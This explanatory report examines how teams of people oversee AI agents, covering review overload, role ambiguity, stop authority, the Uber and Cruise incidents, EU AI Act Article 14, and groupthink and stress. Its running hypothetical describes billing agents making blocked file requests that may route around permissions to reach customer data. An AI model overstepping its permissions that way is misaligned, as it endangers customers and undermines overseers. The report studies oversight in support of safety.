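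### When AI writes more than people can review

The best data on how a growing load affects human review come from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

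By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but if the 89 percent figure applies to early 2025, the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold.

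The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39 percent to 21 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and approved the rest with less scrutiny. But a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say, so approving without comment is only a rough sign of inattention.

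He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain later. The study also did not measure what reviewers understood about the changes they approved.

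Some of the decline in human review was also deliberate. The company had more changes than its people could read, and late in the study it began to let AI review and automatic approval handle some pull requests. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that people were as likely to review AI-written ones as others, so reviewers were not neglecting AI's work in particular.

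Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed over the period. For people who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 percent. Since their work already received less review in early 2024, the agents may account for only part of the gap between these people and everyone else.

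A lack of code review reduces team awareness even when the code is sound. If Imran runs a fleet of agents and nobody else reads their output, he is the only person who might be able to explain a change when Ruth gets an alert about it, and he may not have read it either.

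## Who may judge, report and stop the system

In the fictional billing team, Ruth watches the alerts, Imran reviews code changes and only Dana can stop the agents. If Imran finds something wrong in an agent's change, it is still unclear whether he should ask Dana to stop the agents, ask Ruth what she has seen, or just reject the change and open the next one. This uncertainty about who must watch, judge, report or act is called role ambiguity, and a team can have it even when every member has a clear job title.

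The company could reduce it by answering four questions for each kind of trouble: who must notice it, who decides what it means, whom that person must tell, and who may act. If nobody has the job of interpreting a blocked file request, Ruth logs and closes it. If Ruth and Imran each think the other will tell Dana, neither tells her. If Dana isn't sure she is allowed to stop agents that customers are waiting for, she may spend the last few minutes looking for someone to ask.

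More than one person may have to act. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct or halt single outputs; in systemic oversight, developers retrain or redesign the system; and in compliance oversight, someone enforces rules and contracts. Dana's stop would deal with this afternoon's problem, but somebody else would have to change how agents get their file permissions.

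Psychologists have mostly studied role ambiguity in ordinary jobs. In a meta-analysis by Tubre and Collins (2000), people who were less sure what their job required tended to do it somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.21). If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 57 of every 100 people with clearer roles than the median would perform above the median, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. This modest link varied in strength with the type of job and with who rated the performance. The correlation doesn't show that unclear roles cause poor work, since managers may also explain less to people who are doing badly. The meta-analysis also looked at how well individuals do their jobs overall, whereas a team of supervisors may go months before it matters who can stop the system.

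### Four conditions spread over three people

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
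- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest gets in the way.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. Sterz and colleagues wrote the definition for one person. They allow that two people can share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but for simplicity they leave out the responsibility of a group as such.

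In the billing team, different people meet different conditions. Suppose that at ten to four Ruth mentions the blocked file requests to Imran, who knows about the four o'clock connection and realises that an agent may be about to reach customer data. He has epistemic access but not enough causal power, because he can reject the change in front of him but can't stop the agent from trying another way. Dana has that power but doesn't know there is anything to stop. The agents go live because neither of them is effective alone, even though together they meet all four conditions.

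Unlike a single overseer, a team therefore depends on reports arriving in time. If Dana checks her messages every 20 minutes and Imran can't tell when she last looked, a message sent at ten to four has an even chance of reaching her in time, so he would do better to phone. Imran can't stop the agents himself, so he is responsible for telling Dana rather than for stopping them.

Each extra step also adds a chance of failure. Ruth must notice a problem, Imran must interpret it and report it to Dana, and Dana must decide to stop the agents. If each of these four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Letting Imran stop the agents himself would remove one step and raise that to 73 percent.

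Dana doesn't have to understand file permissions, though. The company could tell her to stop the agents whenever Imran asks and to hear his reasons afterwards. Imran would then have causal power through her, and she would only need to know that he had asked. But nobody would check his reasons before the agents stopped.

The other two conditions are harder to share. If Dana is distracted, an attentive Ruth can make up for it only if she can do Dana's job. One person's intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct an AI system's unfairness, when the only way to correct it is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. If Dana answers for the launch date as well as for safety, she has a similar reason to hope that Imran is wrong. Giving the authority to stop the system to someone with no stake in the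 launch would avoid this conflict, but that person might know less about what would be lost by stopping.

### Patriot crews who confirmed the machine's answer

A person can have the authority to decide and still leave the judgment to a machine. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can identify and fire on incoming missiles and aircraft without human input. It was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, somebody mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

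*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the errors in the 2003 Patriot incidents partly to Army policy. Guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgment. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, so crews had reason to trust it. But in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the engagement, and that person did so on the basis of a wrong identification.

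In those cases it was clear who could act, and that person acted, but no one interpreted the radar track independently of the machine. Adding an approval step would not have helped much, because the crews already had one. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed the incidents in 2005, blamed the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as well as people.

The Navy's Aegis system has similar automatic modes, but several qualified sailors are assigned to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. It advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. If time was short and the right reply didn't come, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy.

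This left the interpretation to people, and on the Vincennes, where the air-warfare roles were confused, they got it wrong. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither policy is fail-safe, which is about as much as a few incidents can support. The comparison can't show which service has the better policy, because the two cases come from different wars and ballistic missiles gave the Army a stronger reason to automate.

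### Uber's single operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in an emergency. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

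Police later found that a driver could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover at 45 miles an hour. That distance is generous, because the officer in the test was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for. The NTSB still thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

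The operator's role was fairly clear, since she was alone in the car and all four questions had the same answer. She had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, but she failed to meet the condition of self-control, or perhaps that of fitting intentions. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB considers long spells of looking away a typical effect of automation complacency.

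Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut its crews from two operators per car to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). Streetsblog (2019), citing Bloomberg, also reports the change. A second operator might have seen the phone, and could have objected or watched the road. But two operators can also both become less attentive, and we can't tell from a single crash how much difference the change made.

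It did make it more important to settle who supervised the operators, and Uber had not done this well. The test division had no dedicated safety manager, and no document set out the roles of the departments and staff who assessed risk. Managers could check video from inside the cars but did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other, but an operator working alone has no colleague in the car to see what she is doing.

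Uber had also removed a technical backup. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

### What Cruise knew, and whom it told

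On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise explained that the car then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated what the company knew and what it told officials. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator.

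The first evidence came from a contractor on the street, who took more than 100 photos and videos and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Someone told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the pictures to the usual chat channel, which he thought was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but its records don't show who looked at the pictures.

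A full video from the car, the most important piece of evidence, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the software didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the car's other data. The crisis management team had started its first meeting of the morning at 6:00, before the notification. Meanwhile, more than 200 employees came and went in an online "war room". Two of them remembered someone there mentioning the dragging but could not say who. Cruise had a playbook that assigned roles in a serious incident, but at least one employee said people hadn't followed it.

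Up to this point, information had not reached the people who needed it. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, its leaders had discussed the dragging and more than 100 employees had been told of it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) says that some of the people briefing officials still learned of it "on the fly", while watching the video in the meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that "certain members" of the briefing teams knew beforehand, so both accounts can be true.

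Those at Cruise who knew about the dragging planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless cars.

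Playing someone a video is not the same as telling them what it shows. Unclear roles explain only part of what happened. Quinn Emanuel also blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a fixation on proving that another driver had caused the accident. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead officials. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the investigation. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but none of the officials who felt misled.

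### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that people can oversee effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state".

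Sterz and colleagues find that this list covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but barely addresses intentions. It also seems not to specify how several overseers should divide these abilities. A company could argue that it complies if Imran can interpret the output and Dana can press the button. The list doesn't explicitly require a reliable way for Imran to reach Dana.

The Act does require two people for one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for different organisations, and one may be the person operating the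 system.

Requiring two people to confirm each match separately gives each of them a veto. If each wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of false matches get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches, the pair rejects almost 10 percent of them. Keeping the checks separate is important because second inspectors may check less when they can see that a reliable colleague has already approved something.

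The two-person rule has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 14 itself. For models of a system already on the market by the relevant date, Article 14 generally will not apply until their design changes significantly.

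One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that standards bodies have published only one, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. It is therefore unclear how a company will prove that its oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that Dana has a stop button. In an experiment, testers could plant a fault with Imran and time how long Dana takes to press the button.

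### Letting anyone stop the system

The simplest way to solve Imran's problem is to give everyone a stop button, but this would lead to more false stops. Suppose Ruth, Imran and Dana would each recognise 70 percent of dangerous situations and wrongly want to stop the agents on 2 percent of ordinary days. If their judgments are independent, the rule for stopping the agents affects the results as follows.

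| Who can stop the agents | Dangers stopped | Days with a false stop, out of 250 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dana alone | 70% | 5 |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 15 |
| Any two who agree | 78% | 0.3 |

Requiring two people to agree does better than Dana alone on both counts, but this assumes that all three see the same evidence, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. If only Imran has seen the permission change, he still has to persuade a colleague before four o'clock. The rule is therefore better suited to people checking the same face match than to people watching different parts of a system.

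Whether ten more false stops a year are worth it depends on the cost of a needless stop, C, and the cost of the harm a timely stop prevents, H. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above C ÷ (C + H). If a needless stop loses $2,000 of work and a timely one prevents a $200,000 leak of customer data, the threshold is about 1 percent. Imran should then ask for a stop whenever he thinks the probability of danger is above that, even if he thinks he is probably wrong.

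This sum leaves out how false stops affect people. After a dozen false stops, Dana may restart the agents without checking why they were stopped. The company might then require a written justification for every stop, but Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who expect to explain an override may hold back even when they have doubts. The requirement could therefore reduce necessary stops as well as false ones. Giving more people a stop button also increases the number who could misuse it.

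Stopping isn't always safe. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while it was pulling over. A billing agent stopped halfway through moving customer records could duplicate some and lose others. Some organisations therefore separate raising an alarm from stopping the system. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. For software, the first stage could be a pause that blocks new actions but lets the current one finish.

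More broadly, roles can be fixed or flexible. With fixed roles, everyone knows whom to tell, but the arrangement fails if that person is away. Flexible roles let people cover for each other, as the sailors on the Palau did when their gyrocompass failed. But they require everyone to know who holds which job at the moment, and the crew of the USS John S. McCain lost track of that when steering control moved between consoles.

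A team can assign each duty to a named person and still let several people share some permissions. Ruth would have to watch the alerts and Imran judge the changes, but either could pause the agents, which would automatically page Dana. Only Dana, or a named deputy when she is away, could restart them. Assigning duties to named people guards against social loafing, because when everyone may press the pause button, each person can leave it to somebody else. Researchers have not yet tested this arrangement on people who supervise AI agents. A company that tries it could start by counting how many pauses were justified.

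## How stress and early agreement fix a team on one interpretation

Ruth, Imran and Dana could know who may stop the billing agents and still let the agents go live, because an hour earlier they had all agreed that nothing was wrong. People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hutchins, who had watched the Palau's navigation team, used computer simulations to explore how communication might make a group more prone to this bias than its members are. He described the simulations in a 1991 chapter, *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition*, and again in *Cognition in the Wild*.

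### How one person settles on a reading

Each simulated person is a small network of linked hypotheses. Compatible hypotheses strengthen each other, and conflicting ones weaken each other. Holyoak and Simon (2021) explain that such a network settles into a stable state in which one set of hypotheses has suppressed the competing ones. This produces a coherent interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

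In October 1978, the captain of the US Coast Guard cutter Cuyahoga saw a vessel ahead at night in Chesapeake Bay. He saw two lights and thought it was a small fishing boat heading the same way as his ship. The gap was closing fast, which fitted his interpretation because a small boat would be slow. The mate had seen three lights and realised that a ship was coming towards them, but he assumed the captain knew. The captain turned left across the path of the ship, which was a freighter, and 11 people on the cutter died in the collision.

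The captain believed he was seeing a slow fishing boat heading in the same direction. These beliefs supported one another, so he took the closing speed as confirmation rather than as a sign that he was wrong. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, regard this kind of reasoning as normal and mostly useful. It goes wrong when an element that is incorrect or given too much weight dominates the others. The label "F-14" may have had this effect on the Vincennes, a case in which Navy specialists spoke of "scenario fulfillment".

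A simulated person's conclusion depends on their starting beliefs, the evidence they receive and how strongly they link one hypothesis to another. Hutchins then connected several networks, each representing one person, so that a hypothesis active in one made the same hypothesis more active in the others. He could vary who talked to whom, about what, when and how persuasively.

### Why early talk can make a group more stubborn than its members

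A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Ruth, Imran and Dana each think an alert is harmless and give that opinion a weight of 0.8. New evidence of danger then arrives with a weight of 1.0. Any of them would change their mind if they were alone, because the evidence outweighs their opinion.

Now suppose they have been talking, and each colleague's opinion adds 0.3 to the harmless side. The weight on that side is then 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4 for each of them, so the same evidence doesn't change anyone's mind, even though all three have seen it and each would have acted on it if working alone.

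The outcome also depends on timing. If Imran had decided that the alert was dangerous before they talked, his 0.3 would count toward dangerous instead. Ruth and Dana would each weigh 1.1 for harmless against 1.3 for dangerous, and both would change their minds.

Hutchins found something similar in his more complex networks. In book passages collected as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), he reports that as persuasiveness increases, the networks "hurry in groups to the available interpretations" and then respond little to further evidence. He thought communication in a real community was "perhaps" rich enough to cause this. He also cites a 1982 study by Robert Buckhout in which groups of witnesses who jointly described a suspect gave more complete descriptions than individuals did, but included significantly more false details.

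Too little communication can also harm a team. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), another collection of passages from the book, considers a group in which one member decides what is true for everyone. The others may find better interpretations, but if these never reach the person in charge, "the wider search might as well have never happened". This is roughly what happened on the Cuyahoga.

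Later models make it harder to draw a general rule. In a different kind of simulation, groups with fewer connections had sometimes learned better, but Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) found that this advantage disappeared under other settings of the model. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2*, show that moderate individual confirmation bias can even help a simulated group, because the group settles more slowly and tests its options for longer. Strong bias can split a group into camps. A stubborn colleague may therefore be useful, as long as the others have not already adopted her view. All of these results come from simulated people, so they show what could happen in a team but not how often it happens.

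### Groupthink

Hutchins's simulations leave out the wish to please others, which the psychologist Irving Janis made central to his 1972 book on groupthink. Groupthink is his term for what happens when a group's drive to agree overrides its appraisal of alternatives. He wanted to explain why able, experienced advisers had supported disastrous policies. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961.

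Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group with little outside contact, a leader who promotes one solution, and no settled procedure for weighing alternatives. It is also more likely if the members have similar backgrounds, have recently failed at something, or face a threat and see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, overlooks the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

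Studies have supported only parts of this theory. In Carrie Leana's *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (1985), student groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer alternatives, as Janis predicted. But members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of groups of strangers, contrary to his prediction. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters score historical accounts of government decisions. Poor structure and procedures predicted symptoms of groupthink, but close ties and outside threats did not.

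Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), objected that most of the evidence for groupthink came from case studies of decisions that had turned out badly. Anyone who starts with a disaster can usually find a doubt that somebody failed to voice, but successful groups may have had just as many unvoiced doubts.

Defenders of groupthink theory reply that a group of students who have just met can't reproduce years of loyalty or a real crisis, and that an experiment on one or two causes doesn't test a theory about many causes acting together. Experiments by Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) give this some support. Groups made poorer decisions when a sense of belonging was combined with a threat to the group's image. But if groupthink needs nearly all of Janis's conditions at once, it will be rare, and the theory will explain little about most teams.

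Robert Baron, in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), suggests that the symptoms of groupthink are common in ordinary groups that meet few of the theory's conditions for it. If so, being newly formed does not protect a team of AI supervisors. The best-supported part of the theory, the effect of a leader stating a preference early, is also the easiest to act on, since the leader can choose when to state it.

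### Threat rigidity and narrowed attention

In groupthink, people have doubts they don't voice, so asking each of them privately should bring out some of those doubts. Stress can also fix a team on one interpretation in ways that private questions would not reveal.

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton introduced the idea of threat rigidity, arguing that organisations under threat take in less information, rely on familiar responses and concentrate control at the top. This can work well against a threat the organisation has met before, but the familiar response may be wrong for a new threat, and fewer people are in a position to change it.

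Stress narrows an individual's attention to what seems most important, so she misses the rest and has no doubt to report. Different explanations seem to fit different people on the Vincennes. Lieutenant Montford said "possible COMAIR", so he wasn't censoring himself. The air adviser passed on the report of a dive without checking his own readout, which looks more like narrowed attention or trust in his colleagues.

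Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested whether stress concentrates authority in a small team. They told 78 male students at a US Navy technical school that each would work with a partner, whom the students saw only on video. For some, the partner was "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked them; for others, he was "Seaman Webster", whom they outranked. The students judged which pattern in each of 25 pairs had more white. Each student chose, saw his partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers had picked patterns with no clear answer and arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time.

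To create stress, the experimenters falsely told half the students that tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a drill the students knew and disliked. They also told these students that only their own final score would count for the team.

| Partner's rank | Took partner's answer, no stress | Took partner's answer, stress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Higher than the student's | 43% | 59% |
| Lower than the student's | 27% | 40% |

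*Share of disagreements in which the student changed his answer*

Under stress, the students who outranked their partners listened to them more, by about as much as the junior students did. If stress concentrated authority, they should have listened less. This seems encouraging for a junior supervisor who has noticed something, but the patterns had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the students became better at recognising a good suggestion or just less sure of themselves. Captain Rogers, for example, was receptive to his crew's reports under stress, including false reports that the aircraft was diving.

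Junior people may also say nothing, in which case a senior person's willingness to listen does not help. Driskell and Salas describe an older study in which airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

### What stress does to teamwork

Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, extended the idea of narrowed attention from what people look at to how they see their jobs. They proposed that people under stress think less about the team's task and more about their own. In their experiment, stress narrowed this team perspective, and teams whose members had a narrower perspective performed worse. The link between stress and poor performance became much weaker after they controlled for the loss of perspective. If Ruth on the billing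 team were stressed, she might clear her alerts faster than usual and stop considering which ones Imran would want to see.

Transactive memory is a team's working knowledge of who knows what. It includes learning each person's specialty, sending new information to the right specialist and getting it back when needed. In *The Effects of Acute Stressors on Transactive Memory and Shared Mental Models*, Ellis (2003) had temporary teams play a command-and-control simulation in which each member had a specialty. Teams under stress developed weaker transactive memory and weaker shared mental models, which helped explain why they performed worse.

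Members' intelligence and sociability did little to protect a team against stress. Information that members shared before the task helped them keep retrieving facts from each other under stress. Stress did less damage to another part of transactive memory, passing new information to the right specialist, when criticism was aimed at the whole team instead of one person. Both results suggest preparing a team before trouble starts. But Ellis studied newly formed teams, and stress may do less damage among colleagues who have worked together for a year, because they learned who knows what before it began.

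Stress may hurt people who depend on each other more than people who work alone. Kanekar, Neelakantan and Lalkaka gave anagrams to female college students, who worked alone or in pairs. Stress reduced the pairs' performance more than it reduced the combined results of people working separately. Anagrams need little coordination, so it is unclear how far this result applies to supervisors, who have to exchange information to do their jobs.

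A team may also be unable to tell that its teamwork is suffering. Brown (2011), in *Teams and Stress*, found that people under heavy quantitative stress, which comes from having too much to do, did not report their team's processes accurately. If a manager asks three overloaded supervisors whether they are keeping each other informed, they may give a sincere but wrong answer, so a message log would be better evidence.

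### Groups that take an AI system's advice

Most research on AI advice involves one person at a time. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a program that American courts have used. Groups discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed. After practising on cases with known outcomes, each person or group judged six defendants.

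| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the program more often whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in correct decisions was too small to be statistically significant. A small difference is expected because the program was right on only 57 percent of the cases in the experiment's pool. Following it more often therefore helped about as often as it hurt.

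Groups would compare better with individuals if the system were more accurate. If people responded in the same way to advice that was right 90 percent of the time, those working alone would be correct in about 61 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.47) and groups in about 72 percent. But groups would still let through 68 percent of the system's errors, compared with 53 percent for individuals, and this difference matters more for supervisors whose main job is to catch rare errors. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a better system more.

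The advice seems to have gained its influence through the way groups discussed it. In the chat logs, many groups opened by saying whether they agreed with the program, and members quoted it to support their own opinions. When they could not agree, some let the program decide. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Deferring to the program ended the disagreement when a closer look might have been most useful.

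Groups whose members judged defendants in more varied ways relied less on the program, but they weren't more accurate. Differing opinions protect a group from following bad advice only if its members can tell which advice is bad, and on this task almost nobody could. The experiment differs from joint supervision because people judged one recommendation at a time and had no system to watch or stop. Also, 22 of the 93 people in the solo condition were there because no group had formed for them, which slightly weakens the random assignment.

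### Judging privately before talking

The simplest precaution is for each supervisor to write down an opinion before hearing anyone else's. Suppose Ruth, Imran and Dana each read an ambiguous event correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. All three will be right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7³) and all three wrong 2.7 percent (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. If Imran and Dana instead follow whatever Ruth says first, they will always agree, but their agreement adds no evidence to Ruth's opinion, which is still right only 70 percent of the time.

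Team members can also judge privately before they see the AI's advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which individuals relied less on wrong advice when the procedure made them think harder about it. In one such procedure, people had to decide before they saw the advice. Participants liked these procedures less than simply receiving the advice.

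But writing down a verdict can make it harder to change. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. A team could avoid this by exchanging evidence before opinions, so that Ruth, Imran and Dana would all report the facts they had before anyone said what they thought those facts meant.

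Sharing more facts may not be enough to improve a team's choice. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, put 1,475 people into 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member had different facts, and a group could identify the best city only by combining them. A language model facilitator got groups to share more information, but they did not make significantly better choices. Human facilitators didn't improve the choices either.

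### Assigning someone to disagree

A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred view, whether or not she agrees with it. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used a devil's advocate made better business recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other.

Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Chiang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people assigned to object often lack conviction and may worry about being accepted by the group. Their teammates also know that objecting is part of the job, which makes the objection easy to dismiss.

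Chiang and colleagues tested whether a language model could act as devil's advocate, since it has no standing in the group to lose. They put 350 people into 120 groups to predict reoffending with advice from an AI system. Members first made a private prediction, then saw the advice and talked. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI's advice or the majority's opinion. It either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout.

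Only the version that kept arguing against the AI's advice significantly improved accuracy, by roughly 7 percentage points at most, or one more correct decision for every two groups that judged eight defendants each. That result is fragile because, even if none of the four versions had any effect, there would be about a one-in-six chance of a difference this large in at least one of them. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

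The improvement also came mostly from cases with defendants like those in the AI system's training data. The researchers had deliberately left one kind of defendant out of that data, and the system was right on only 37.5 percent of the test cases of that kind. The devil's advocate did not reliably help in these unfamiliar cases, where supervisors would need it most, perhaps because it had no information about the system's training data.

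It also had a social drawback. Groups that argued with the most effective version were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. On a five-point scale, they rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups with no devil's advocate. They also wrote about 198 more words than those groups, which takes five minutes at 40 words a minute. Some people ignored the model once it started repeating itself. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models of 2026, which might argue better, but a more persuasive model could also talk a group out of a correct decision.

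Later studies looked at groups with unequal power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the group would make the same decision anyway. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of helping an outnumbered member. When the language model made its own arguments against the majority, the discussion became broader and the atmosphere improved. When it reworded the member's own message to hide who had sent it, people often felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. In a small group, the others can often guess who disagrees, and the member loses control of the wording, so anonymity can be less safe than a company might expect.

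### Asking the leader to speak last

If Dana opens a discussion by saying that the alert is probably nothing, Ruth and Imran have to contradict the person who decides if they disagree. Leana's experiment suggests that they would then discuss fewer possibilities. In the tear-gas experiment, junior students under stress switched to a lieutenant's answer in 59 percent of disagreements, even though the lieutenant gave no reasons. Both results support having Dana speak last, but neither experiment tested this directly. Speaking last also doesn't help if the others already know what she thinks, for instance because she has talked about the launch all week.

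The rule takes little time, since three people can speak in any order. But the leader may have facts that the others need. If Dana doesn't mention the four o'clock connection until the end, Ruth and Imran will judge the alert without knowing how urgent it is. She should share her facts at the start and hold back only her opinion until the others have spoken.

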